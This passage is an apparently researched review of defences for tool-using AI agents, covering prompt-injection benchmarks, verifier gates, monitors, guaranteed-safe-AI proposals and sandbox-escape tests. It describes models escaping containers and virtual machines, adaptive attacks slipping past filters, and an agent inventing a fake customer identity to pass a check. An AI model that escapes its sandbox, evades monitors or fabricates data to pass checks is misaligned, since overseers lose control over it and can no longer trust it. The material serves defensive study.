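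Log-ins are easy to foresee, but many other steps aren't. AgentDyn also has a code repository that rejects an upload because of a conflict, an invitation that takes effect only when someone clicks a link in an email, and a download folder that turns out not to exist. Planning for all such cases makes plans very long, as Foerster and colleagues found with computer-using agents.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a system that has the planner write five plans from the same trusted input and then merges them, because any single plan may omit an important screen. COBRA also sets limits on the agent's web requests for each branch and switches them when the agent changes branches. Five plans will cover more situations than one, but they still won't include a step the planner could not have predicted.

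### What AgentDyn found

Li and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, so the steps are predictable: the agent reads the file and then sends money. AgentDojo's data also rarely contains helpful instructions. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan, or by ignoring every instruction from outside, even if the agent would then fail at tasks that require a new plan or depend on such instructions.

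AgentDyn has 60 tasks, 20 each in shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life. Each one requires replanning and includes at least one outside instruction that the agent must follow to finish. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives as examples a one-time-password check, a checkout confirmation and a form to fill in. Pairing each task with nine or ten attackers' goals produces 560 attack cases. The tasks average 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, with 33 tools available, compared with 3.5 steps, 1.4 applications and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

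The attacker's text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as a banner advertisement. In AgentDojo, by contrast, it can appear in the main text of an innocent person's website, so even in principle it is hard to tell whose instruction it is.

The table shows the main results for three of the four base models. Each cell gives utility without an attack, followed by the attack success rate.

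| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% / 38% | 52% / 21% | 60% / 12% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63% / 31% | 52% / 24% | 57% / 11% |
| Spotlighting | 55% / 28% | 58% / 17% | 58% / 4% |
| Tool Filter | 8% / 4% | 2% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Progent | 7% / 2% | 25% / 2% | 13% / 0% |
| DRIFT | 30% / 1% | 37% / 1% | 33% / 3% |

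Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after every tool call, and spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text. Both change only what the model reads. They preserve utility but stop few attacks, except when spotlighting is used with Claude.

The other four restrict what the agent can do, and all of them greatly reduce its utility. Tool Filter removes every tool that the request doesn't seem to need, so an agent sent to buy a kettle may be unable to read email when the code arrives. Progent can add tools during the task, but Li and colleagues found that it had trouble assigning the right permissions among so many tools, and its errors accumulated until it was blocking almost everything useful. DRIFT also derives its limits from an initial plan, but it uses a validator to allow some departures from that plan, which probably explains why it kept the most utility of the four.

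The fourth base model, Llama 3.3 70B, solved only 10% of the tasks undefended, so there was little room to measure how much defences reduce the number of tasks solved. But Meta SecAlign, a version that Meta trained to resist injected instructions, solved 55%, with an attack success rate of 9%. Li and colleagues consider it a more practical candidate for deployment than the other defences, although spotlighting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on both measures. Training a model to resist injected instructions shouldn't make it solve five times as many tasks, so the two set-ups may have differed in some other way.

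Filters that scan incoming text for attacks also did badly. ProtectAI's detector left GPT-4o unable to complete any task because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. With PromptGuard 2, utility was 60% without an attack but only 21% under attack, because the filter discards the entire tool output when it detects an injection, including the parts the agent needs.

CaMeL's attack success rates of 0% are no evidence that the defence separates attacks from legitimate requests, because an agent that completes no tasks is also unlikely to complete the attacker's. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) tests for this by giving the agent each attacker's goal as a direct request from the user. A good defence should let the agent carry out the request, since it now comes from the user.

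Li and colleagues' test setup probably made the plan-first designs look somewhat worse than they would in use. Agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation when something unexpected came up, such as a request for a one-time code, so the researchers told them to complete every task without asking. In practice, someone could answer. CaMeL may also have lacked suitable policies. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests in *AutoDojo* because it would have needed extensive policies for each set of tasks.

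### Do the results hold for newer models?

The four base models in the main results were already old when the benchmark came out. Li and colleagues chose them because newer ones had probably seen the standard attack wording in training, which would hide weaknesses in the defences. They also ran eight other models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The security results are now dated. Without defenses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 72% of the tasks, and 0.9% of the attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted the attacks to each scenario, the success rate rose to 3.0%, and to 5.6% for GPT-5.1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models, so these figures are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. Some newer models were also much easier to attack. For example, 11.7% of attacks on Kimi K2.5 succeeded.

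The finding that these defenses reduce utility has held up better. CaMeL scored zero on utility with all twelve models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent reduced utility from 72% to 17% and DRIFT reduced it to 28%, while both cut the attack success rate from 0.9% to 0.2%. Few companies would accept that tradeoff unless a single successful attack could be ruinous.

None of the twelve models is among the strongest of late 2026. A better planner will foresee more branches, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered performance less for their two strongest models than for the others, but on tasks that could mostly be planned in advance. Better models should narrow the gap on AgentDyn, but they probably can't close it while the planner isn't allowed to learn anything from the page.

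### The 94% and 5% finding

Dantas and colleagues draw a more general warning from one study in their survey, in which enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They call this the most consequential finding they reviewed, and attribute it to blocked agents looking for another unsafe route. If that were generally true, it would be a problem for every gate, including the simple ones.

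The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), used the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the forerunner of the benchmark on which Reddy and colleagues tested their gates. The danger in these tasks is that an agent breaks the company's procedures, for example by changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity. There is no attacker. The researchers ran 2,970 conversations with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

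They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted on its own. In the second, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier that checked each action before it ran. The third also spelled out the company's rules in the verifier's prompt. A rejected action went back to the agent with a reason. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal ran anyway, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of the conversations that had a verifier. The main measure was the safe success rate, the share of conversations that ended in the right database state without any violations along the way.

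This is poor evidence against deterministic gates, since the verifier was a language model and the agent could override it by persisting. The low safe success rate also can't be attributed to enforcement. It was between 0% and 2.6% without any verifier, depending on the model and the tasks, and between 0% and 4.7% with the verifier that knew the rules. Both models were bad at following the procedures, and neither completed even 30% of the tasks, whether or not it followed the procedures.

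Most of the violations came from agents making up identifiers. In one conversation, the customer was reluctant to share personal details and asked for another way to verify their identity. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the system accepted it, and the benchmark recorded a success. This agent was running without a verifier, so it can't have made up the details to get around one.

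Rejections alone also seem to have done little harm. Across the two arrangements with a verifier, agents succeeded, safely or not, in 21.3% of conversations with no rejections or tool errors and 18.7% of those with only rejections. The rate fell to 7.7% in conversations with both rejections and tool errors.

The 94% figure is less reliable than it looks. It is the highest figure, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and Sah and colleagues describe it as a share of non-compliant actions in one place and of conversations in another. In the same retail runs with the rule-aware verifier, 20.9% of tasks succeeded with a violation and 0.6% succeeded without one, so many violations must have got past the verifier.

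Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low and know of no replication. They hypothesize that blocking might make things worse because an agent that has just been refused is in a situation that was rare in its training, so it may make more mistakes. If it errs at a rate of ε per step in such situations, the number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε, so doubling the length of the task could quadruple the mistakes. No study in the survey tests this hypothesis.

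As a remedy, Sah and colleagues propose a deterministic gate that checks whether every identifier in a call appeared earlier in the data the agent retrieved. This would have stopped "John Doe". Reddy and colleagues' results also suggest that such gates can help. On the airline tasks where one of their gates intervened, gpt-5.2's success rate rose from 33% to 67%.

Recovery after a block still depends on the model. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly hit the same gate and failed all five attempts. The gates also made gpt-5.2 perform worse on three tasks. These are drawbacks of enforcement, but they are far less severe than a 5% safe completion rate.

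### Letting the page suggest and the user authorise

AgentDyn is stronger evidence than the 94% finding, but it covers only the designs that Li and colleagues tested. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) argues that defences have confused where the idea for an action came from with whether the user authorised it. On this view, a page may suggest a log-in as long as the suggestion doesn't count as permission.

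The paper's system is called SARA. It leaves the agent free to read everything and plan as it goes, and it works between the agent and the tools. For the kettle, it would go roughly like this:

1. **Write a contract.** A language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects, such as buying this kettle from this shop. It does so before any outside text arrives.
2. **Look for suggestions.** A separate model call examines each tool output without the context of the user's goal, and asks whether the text alone would prompt someone to use a tool. Both log-in instructions would. SARA records the suggested action and its details without deciding whether the text is malicious.
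3. **Review the calls.** Once a suggestion has appeared, every call with a real side effect needs authorisation. Most reading and searching continues without it.

A call c passes the review only if it meets three conditions:

authorised(c) = goal(c) ∧ chain(c) ∧ arguments(c)

The call has to fall within the contract. Anything it depends on has to come from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded. Each argument needs support from the user's request, that history, or a harmless default. Logging in to the shop should pass because the purchase requires it, but sending the password to the advertiser's site should fail because nothing the user asked for supports that destination.

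SARA also prevents an attacker from making a value trusted by repeating it. If an address first appears in an instruction, finding it again in a later search result doesn't count as support. This rule could in principle block a legitimate one-time code if the shop's email phrases it as an instruction to enter that code. In the tests, though, removing the rule hardly changed utility and raised the attack success rate from 0.17% to 0.75%.

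SARA's headline results are good. With GPT-4o-mini on what the paper calls AgentDyn, it reduced the attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.17%, while utility without attacks fell from 65% to 56%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the attack success rate fell from 30.9% to 0.63% and utility from 79% to 67%. CaMeL stopped slightly more attacks, but its utility was only 25% with GPT-4o-mini and 49% with Gemini.

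Those CaMeL figures are surprising, given that Li and colleagues measured zero with twelve models. The likely explanation is that the two papers used different tasks. The AgentDyn in the SARA paper has 141 ordinary tasks, not 60, and the extra ones are probably from AgentDojo. The paper's AgentDojo set has 92 tasks, which would leave 49 from AgentDyn. The numbers of attack cases fit this too. The paper doesn't say so, but if it is right, simple subtraction gives a rough result for the open-ended tasks alone. For GPT-4o-mini:

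- undefended: 65.0% of 141 − 72.5% of 92 ≈ 25 tasks out of 49, or 51%
- with SARA: 56.0% of 141 − 66.7% of 92 ≈ 18 tasks out of 49, or 36%

By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite falls from 63% to 41%. Two open-weight models lose much more, with Llama 3.3 70B falling from 45% to 12% and Qwen3-32B from 43% to 7%. CaMeL scores about zero with GPT-4o-mini and 7% with Gemini, which supports Li and colleagues' result. SARA's attack success rate stays below 1% with both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.

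SARA answers part of the objection. With the two models in its main tests, agents using SARA could do roughly two-thirds of the open-ended work that undefended agents could, while agents using CaMeL could do almost none. Over-defence on the scale that AgentDyn found is therefore a fault of particular designs. The remaining loss is large, though, and SARA used 2.2 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent.

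SARA also lacks the formal guarantee that made gates attractive, as its paper acknowledges. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem covers only a gate that contains no language model, and SARA uses language models to write the contract, look for suggestions and judge whether a call has support. An attacker who can't influence the contract might still word a page so that the reviewing model misjudges a call.

The tests used four standard phrasings of each attack, none of them adapted to SARA, so they didn't look for such wording. In tests by Ma and colleagues, one filter stopped every fixed attack, but attacks that adapted to it succeeded 28% of the time. Where the user had left the choice of action to outside content, they succeeded 64% of the time. SARA works differently from a filter and may hold up better, but its 0.17% doesn't measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

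How far any such design can go depends on how much the user's request specifies. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDyn's 60 tasks on this basis. In 18 the request is fully specified, in 30 it leaves some details open, and in 12 it leaves open what the agent should do at all. A contract has something to enforce in the first two groups, 48 tasks in all. In one AgentDyn scenario, however, the agent must follow instructions John has emailed about updating a code repository. A contract could confine the agent to that repository, but the request gives no basis for distinguishing John's instructions from a line someone else has inserted into his email. The SARA paper excludes this kind of unconditional delegation from its scope.

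## Can the rules for open-ended work be written down?

The refund limit, CaMeL's policies and SARA's contract all depend on someone stating in advance what the agent may do. Control engineers have done this for decades with machines whose main software they can't fully trust. Their methods work well, but they rely on conditions that are mostly missing in office work.

### Where fixed rules are enough

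The Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s, pairs a simple controller that they understand fully with a complex one that performs better but that nobody can prove is safe. A monitor measures the machine's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident.

Say a neural network is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. The brakes can reduce the car's speed by 5 metres per second every second, so the distance it needs to stop is:

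v² / 2b = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

The monitor checks the distance ten times a second. The car travels about 2 metres between checks and may speed up slightly, so the engineers set the switch at 45 metres for this speed. Beyond that distance the network can do anything, and at 45 metres the simple controller brakes, so the monitor doesn't need to predict the network's next action.

Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Engineers first use a model of the environment to compute a set of safe states, S. A state belongs to S if the program always has some action that keeps it inside S, whatever the environment does. In any state s, the shield permits only actions that are certain to stay inside:

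allowed(s) = {a : every state that could follow a is in S}

A shield removes the dangerous options and lets the learner choose among the rest, whereas Simplex replaces the complex controller in an emergency. For example, a cleaning robot with a shield can try any route across a landing that doesn't take it down the stairs.

Both methods need a state that instruments can measure, an agreed definition of danger, and a fallback that is safe whatever state the machine is in. Switching off isn't always safe: *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that disabling a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan of a British research programme, likewise describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour engineers certify.

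When these conditions hold, fixed rules can work very well. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that software enforces as an agent runs, achieved full compliance in autonomous driving tests, eliminated all hazardous actions in robot tests, and prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents.

### Forty-three billion sequences

With AgentDyn's 33 tools and roughly seven steps per task, an agent could make 33⁷, or about 43 billion, different sequences of tool calls, even before counting the values in each call. Nobody could review them all. One rule per tool would mean writing only 33 rules, but those rules cannot cover the combined effect of several calls.

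One rule can cover many sequences, so the problem is less severe than their number makes it seem. If one of the tools reads private files and another sends email, a rule against sending email after reading a private file excludes about 740 million of the sequences.

Rules about the order of steps also work in practice when a company knows the right order, such as checking a customer's identity before opening the account. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which enforces such rules while the model is writing its tool call and steers the model towards a call that complies. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

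Deciding which sequences to exclude is harder. The rule about private files would prevent a leak, but it would also stop an agent from looking up a customer's contract and emailing them the renewal date. To allow that exception, the gate would need information on whose contract it is and who may be told about it.

The same tool call is often harmful one day and routine the next. An agent that emails a sales forecast to an investor on Monday may be leaking confidential information. If the company publishes the forecast on Tuesday morning, sending it that afternoon is harmless, although the tool, recipient and attachment are the same. A gate could check the publication date, but only if someone had thought of the rule and the date was in a database.

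Some distinctions aren't recorded in any database. A coding agent that deletes a failing test may be removing an obsolete check or hiding a bug. The gate receives the same file-deletion request in both cases, and telling them apart requires understanding what the program is supposed to do.

### What a monitor can enforce

A mechanism that monitors a program as it runs cannot enforce some policies, even if their author knows exactly what they want. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) precisely characterises the policies that such a mechanism can enforce. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, these are at most the safety properties.

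In the technical sense used here, a policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point and nothing later can undo the breach. The ban on sending email after reading a private file is a safety property. Its monitor needs only two states, "nothing private read yet" and "something private read", and blocks email in the second. Schneider calls such monitors security automata. The refund shop's daily cap is also a safety property, and its monitor uses the running total as its state.

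A monitor may not be able to enforce a duty to act. If the policy is that every complaint eventually gets an answer, the agent never definitely breaks it, because it could still answer tomorrow. A deadline makes a breach definite, but a monitor that can only block actions still can't make the agent reply. A monitor that can insert its own actions could forward the complaint to a manager on the last day.

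Secrecy is also hard to write rules for, because the record of a single run doesn't show whether an answer gave away a secret. Suppose a colleague asks an agent whether the boss is free on Thursday, and it answers no. Whether this reveals a secret merger meeting depends on what the agent would have answered if there had been no meeting. Systems such as FIDES therefore withhold every answer derived from the calendar from people who aren't allowed to read the calendar, including many answers that would have revealed nothing.

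### Does undecidability rule out containment?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016, published in a journal in 2021), makes the much stronger claim that no wrapper could contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. The argument relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

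The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T stops, carries out a harmful operation.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
4. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no such checker.

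The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is valid, but its conclusion about containment depends on a strict definition. They call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A gate that blocked every harmful program but also blocked even one harmless program would not meet this definition.

A gate that denies by default doesn't need to predict what the program will do. It can let T run inside a sandbox. If T never stops, the program never requests the harmful operation. If T stops, the program makes the request, and the gate refuses it because no rule permits it. Either way, the gate prevents the harm without solving the halting problem. An operator can also set a time limit, since running a program for an hour shows whether it stops within an hour.

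Prediction is still sometimes possible despite undecidability. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that an algorithm may answer the halting problem correctly for some inputs. A gate that must approve a whole script before it runs can pass the scripts it proves harmless and reject the rest. If the gate always reaches a verdict and never passes a harmful script, the theorem implies that it will reject some harmless ones. The theorem doesn't indicate how many, or whether rejecting them would matter in practice.

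Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as train schedulers, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty can't be restricted in that way. This is a better argument than the theorem, but it is about how useful a contained machine would be.

The deny-by-default reply also has a weakness. It works because the harm in the proof is an explicit operation that the gate can recognise. A real agent might do harm through a misleading paragraph in an email it is allowed to send, and the gate can't block that without a rule for identifying misleading paragraphs. Denying by default removes the need to predict what the program will do, but someone still has to specify which actions are acceptable.

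In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) start from the same mathematics and reach a more practical conclusion. Since nobody can check whether an arbitrary model is aligned, they propose building a guarantee of alignment into the system's architecture, including a constraint that the system always halts.

### Letting a model write the rules

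Even where suitable rules exist, turning them into code takes a lot of work. For MedAgentBench, a benchmark of agents that handle medical records, an earlier team prepared a safety policy of 88 rules in English but hand-coded only 23. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used language models to do the coding.

The process has four stages:

1. **Describe the tools.** Ordinary software turns the tool descriptions into a schema that lists the possible actions and the data each one takes.
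2. **Draft the rules.** A model, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the agent's instructions and the English policy and writes rules in Cedar, a language for access policies.
3. **Check the form.** Conventional software looks for syntax errors, references to things that don't exist, and rules that contradict each other or have no effect.
4. **Check the meaning.** Another model judges whether the rules match the English. If either check finds a fault, the first model tries again.

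A deterministic engine then applies the finished rules.

Mondl and colleagues tested the rules by replaying recorded benchmark runs through the engine. On ordinary tasks with no attacker, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record. These included 85 of 86 such runs from an agent that already had the earlier team's hand-coded safeguards and had broken none of those 23 rules.

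The researchers present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy and don't claim to have measured utility. But a gate that refused every write would have scored even higher. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm before anything is written. The recorded runs probably rarely included that exchange. If so, the blocks were correct under the policy, but they don't show whether a hospital could get any work done with these rules.

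The final engine is deterministic, but uncertainty enters at several earlier points, including the translation. On a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into a formal language were well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models probably do much better, but software that checks only a rule's form can't detect a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning, so checking the meaning depends on a second model's judgment.

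The translation into Cedar rules also omits every instruction that requires judgement, such as not to fill in details the user never gave, or to refuse requests for patient data unrelated to care. Because the rules allow any action that no rule forbids, they permit what the omitted instructions prohibit. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended forbidding any action that no rule allows for this reason.

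The rules also depend on facts that someone has to establish. Cedar keeps no record of earlier events, so a separate program reads the conversation and supplies statements such as "the user asked for urgency". It searches for words such as "rush" and "hurry", so a doctor who writes "no rush" might authorise an urgent order. For the rule that patient data may be used only for care, the gate checks that the agent entered "patient care" as its purpose, but an agent with any other purpose could enter the same words.

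Mondl and colleagues warn that if the rules are too narrow, developers may turn the protection off entirely.

### When the facts change after the check

A correct rule can still produce a wrong decision if the facts change before the action takes effect. Say the shop's gate approves a $90 refund at noon. At 12:01 the fraud team freezes the customer's account, and at 12:02 the payment system sends the money.

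Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, proposes checking again at the moment of execution. When the gate approves an action a, it issues a single-use token:

τ = MAC(a, π(z), n)

Here z is the current state of the system, and π(z) is the part of it that matters for the decision, such as who authorised the action and under which policy. The number n is unique, so the agent can't use the same approval twice. MAC is a code computed with a secret key, which makes any tampering detectable. Just before the money moves, the software checks the token against the current facts. If the action or the relevant facts have changed, it stops the payment.

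Shu took 10,302 actions that agents had proposed in AgentDojo and simulated changes between approval and execution. The changes made 4,403 of the actions invalid.

| Check at the moment of execution | Invalid actions carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 4,403 |
| The action is the same | 2,665 |
| The authorisation and state are the same | 1,719 |
| Both | 0 |

All four versions let through all 5,899 valid actions. The perfect result is less impressive than it looks because the simulated changes affected facts that the full check was designed to compare. In a broader set of 2,560 attacks written by another team, 25% still took effect, and most of those exploited facts that π left out, such as where a piece of data came from.

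Including too many facts can block valid actions. An earlier version compared the identification number of each authorisation, so it blocked valid actions whenever the system reissued an equivalent authorisation under a new number. Someone has to decide which changes matter, because cryptography can't settle that. The second check also doesn't prevent prompt injection. In the original AgentDojo runs, 1.6% of attacks succeeded with or without it, because it only detects changes made after the gate approves an action, and a wrongly approved action hasn't changed.

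### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to replace rules about actions with rules about their consequences. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

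One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification excludes sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the verifier passes an order only if its risk stays below a set limit. An ordinary gate that compares orders with a list of banned sequences would miss a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that the verifier has proved safe over n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least:

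(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, the guarantee falls from about 90% over 100 steps to about 37% over 1,000. Keeping the same guarantee over a longer task therefore requires a better model, and someone has to justify the value of ε.

They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. That seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, where nobody can inspect it, and the proposal needs a model that people can trust.

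People are especially hard to model, and most of what an office agent does takes effect through people who read its messages. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. The set for a car might include every way a pedestrian could step into the road. An email to a customer would have to be safe under every way the customer might misunderstand or act on it, so very few emails would pass.

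The specification may be even harder to write than the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues say that specifications are routine for controllers but increasingly difficult in open-ended settings. People disagree about what counts as harm, and whether advice harms someone can depend on many facts about their life. Measurable substitutes for harm tend to fail once a capable system optimises for them. If the shop measured harm by the number of complaints, for example, its agent could reduce that number by making complaints harder to submit.

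They respond that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI can help draft and criticise specifications. The first point is a fair comparison, but it doesn't make specifications easier to write. Mondl and colleagues tried using AI in this way, and their results show how much of an English policy can be lost in its formal version.

Another serious objection in 2024 was that proving even simple properties of software required scarce experts. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of that work, and this part of their proposal has held up best.

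Dalrymple led a £59 million attempt to put the proposal into practice at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA (2025) planned to use a formal world model and safety specifications to build a "gatekeeper" that would identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Demonstrations would follow in physical systems such as energy grids.

The plan changed within a year. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the project because general models were likely to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. According to Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as director, the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof.

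ARIA also cancelled the second phase of physical demonstrations and turned to cybersecurity. The demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than offering everyone a general chatbot. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time.

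These reasons concern timing and politics, so they don't show that the gatekeeper was technically impossible. But the change also means the programme won't run the larger tests it had planned.

The new focus could still improve wrappers. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of correctness, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. If proofs took less work to produce, they could provide similar assurance for the gate and sandbox code. But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

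## How well do sandboxes hold against agents that can find software flaws?

A sandbox with perfect rules still fails if the software enforcing them has a flaw that lets the agent out. Escaping through such a flaw used to take rare skills, and most operators could assume that nothing inside their sandboxes had them. They can no longer safely assume this about the strongest agents. The risk depends largely on how much the agent's environment shares with the host, the computer it runs on.

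### What the agent shares with the host

The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. An agent that takes over the host's kernel controls the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, separated from the host's by a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones.

| Isolation | What the agent's environment shares with the host | Cost in speed | Cost in usefulness |
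|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | Very small | Very small |
| gVisor | The kernel, though a substitute kernel handles most requests first | Slower file and network operations | Some programs don't run |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, the emulated disks and network cards, and the processor | A whole operating system has to start | Someone has to choose which files and tools to share |
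| Separate machine with a one-way link | Only the link | A computer for each agent, and slow transfers | No live information or conversation |

A one-way link is hardware that can carry data in only one direction. If it leads inward, users can send the agent documents, but someone has to carry the results out by hand. If it leads outward, the agent can send out its results, but nobody can send it anything new. Either way, the agent can't look anything up while it works.

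Sandboxes can make agents less useful, and this has shaped Anthropic's products. In the claude.ai chatbot, Claude runs code in gVisor on Anthropic's servers, where it can't see the user's computer and the files disappear after each session. Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, needs the user's files, so Anthropic put it in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Anthropic later moved the agent's main program out and left only code execution inside. Business customers also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

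### SandboxEscapeBench

Much open-source agent software relies on plain containers. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published SandboxEscapeBench, which measures how well models can break out of containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks, graded from 1 to 5. For each task, the researchers deliberately added a known weakness to a container. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly common configuration mistakes, which a professional could exploit in under half an hour. The higher levels involve flaws in the container software or the kernel and often take several steps.

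The model gets a shell and has to read a file on the host. It is told that it is in a container, but not what the weakness is. The host is itself a virtual machine, so a successful escape leads only into another sandbox.

The first models tested had five attempts at each task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the harder tasks, succeeding in 40% of attempts at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. Many attempts cost about $1.

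The researchers had to revise the paper within two months because Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. Fourteen of its attempts failed, which would be about 16% if the researchers ran all 90 attempts. In each failure the sandbox crashed, usually because of something the model did while trying to get out. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable if somebody is monitoring the sandbox, but a system that automatically restarts crashed sandboxes would give the agent another try.

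Some of the improvement came from a larger token budget. The newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the first group, and success on the benchmark tends to rise with the number of tokens. Comparing the two sets of results therefore doesn't measure how much the models themselves improved. This may not matter much to an operator, since an agent left to run for days also has a large token budget.

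The benchmark also doesn't test previously unknown flaws, hypervisor escapes or hardware leaks. Nobody monitors the agent, so it doesn't have to avoid detection. A fully patched and carefully configured container would have none of the 18 weaknesses, so the results don't show how likely an agent is to escape from one. But the agents tested were simple and had no web search, so a better-equipped agent might do better.

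The most realistic escapes may be the ones that Marchand and colleagues didn't plan. During development, models found four unintended ways out. Two used default login details that the researchers had overlooked in the virtual machine, even though they knew the models would try to escape.

They advise treating plain containers as insufficient by default. They cite the NCSC, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

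### Tests against virtual machines

A hypervisor turned out not to be enough in a test by the security firm Trail of Bits. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an engineer describes asking GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to get out of an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer and read a file on the host. The engineer ran three rounds and updated the host after each of the first two:

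1. **The host as it was.** The model used a flaw that researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier. It crashed the host after about an hour instead of reading the file, but the engineer counted this as a win.
2. **All the updates its Linux distribution offered.** The model escaped through flaws that developers had already fixed, but whose fixes had not reached the distribution.
3. **The newest version of the virtualisation software.** After working for many hours, the model escaped with a combination of flaws, three of them previously unknown.

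The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the test in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) and said of the idea, "It won't work".

The set-up favoured the model. It started outside the virtual machine so that crashes wouldn't interrupt it, and it could download research papers and source code. The host also ran an old distribution with some of its processor's protections switched off, although the final escape didn't depend on those. The test also used only one computer, rather than a series of controlled trials. But many developers run agents similarly, and the third round shows that installing updates promptly wouldn't have been enough to protect them.

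The engineer then tested the model against Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine (microVM) that Amazon designed with few emulated devices to leave fewer places for flaws. The model crashed the host again but did not escape. Trail of Bits concluded that Firecracker is a much harder target, but said the model might have escaped with more time.

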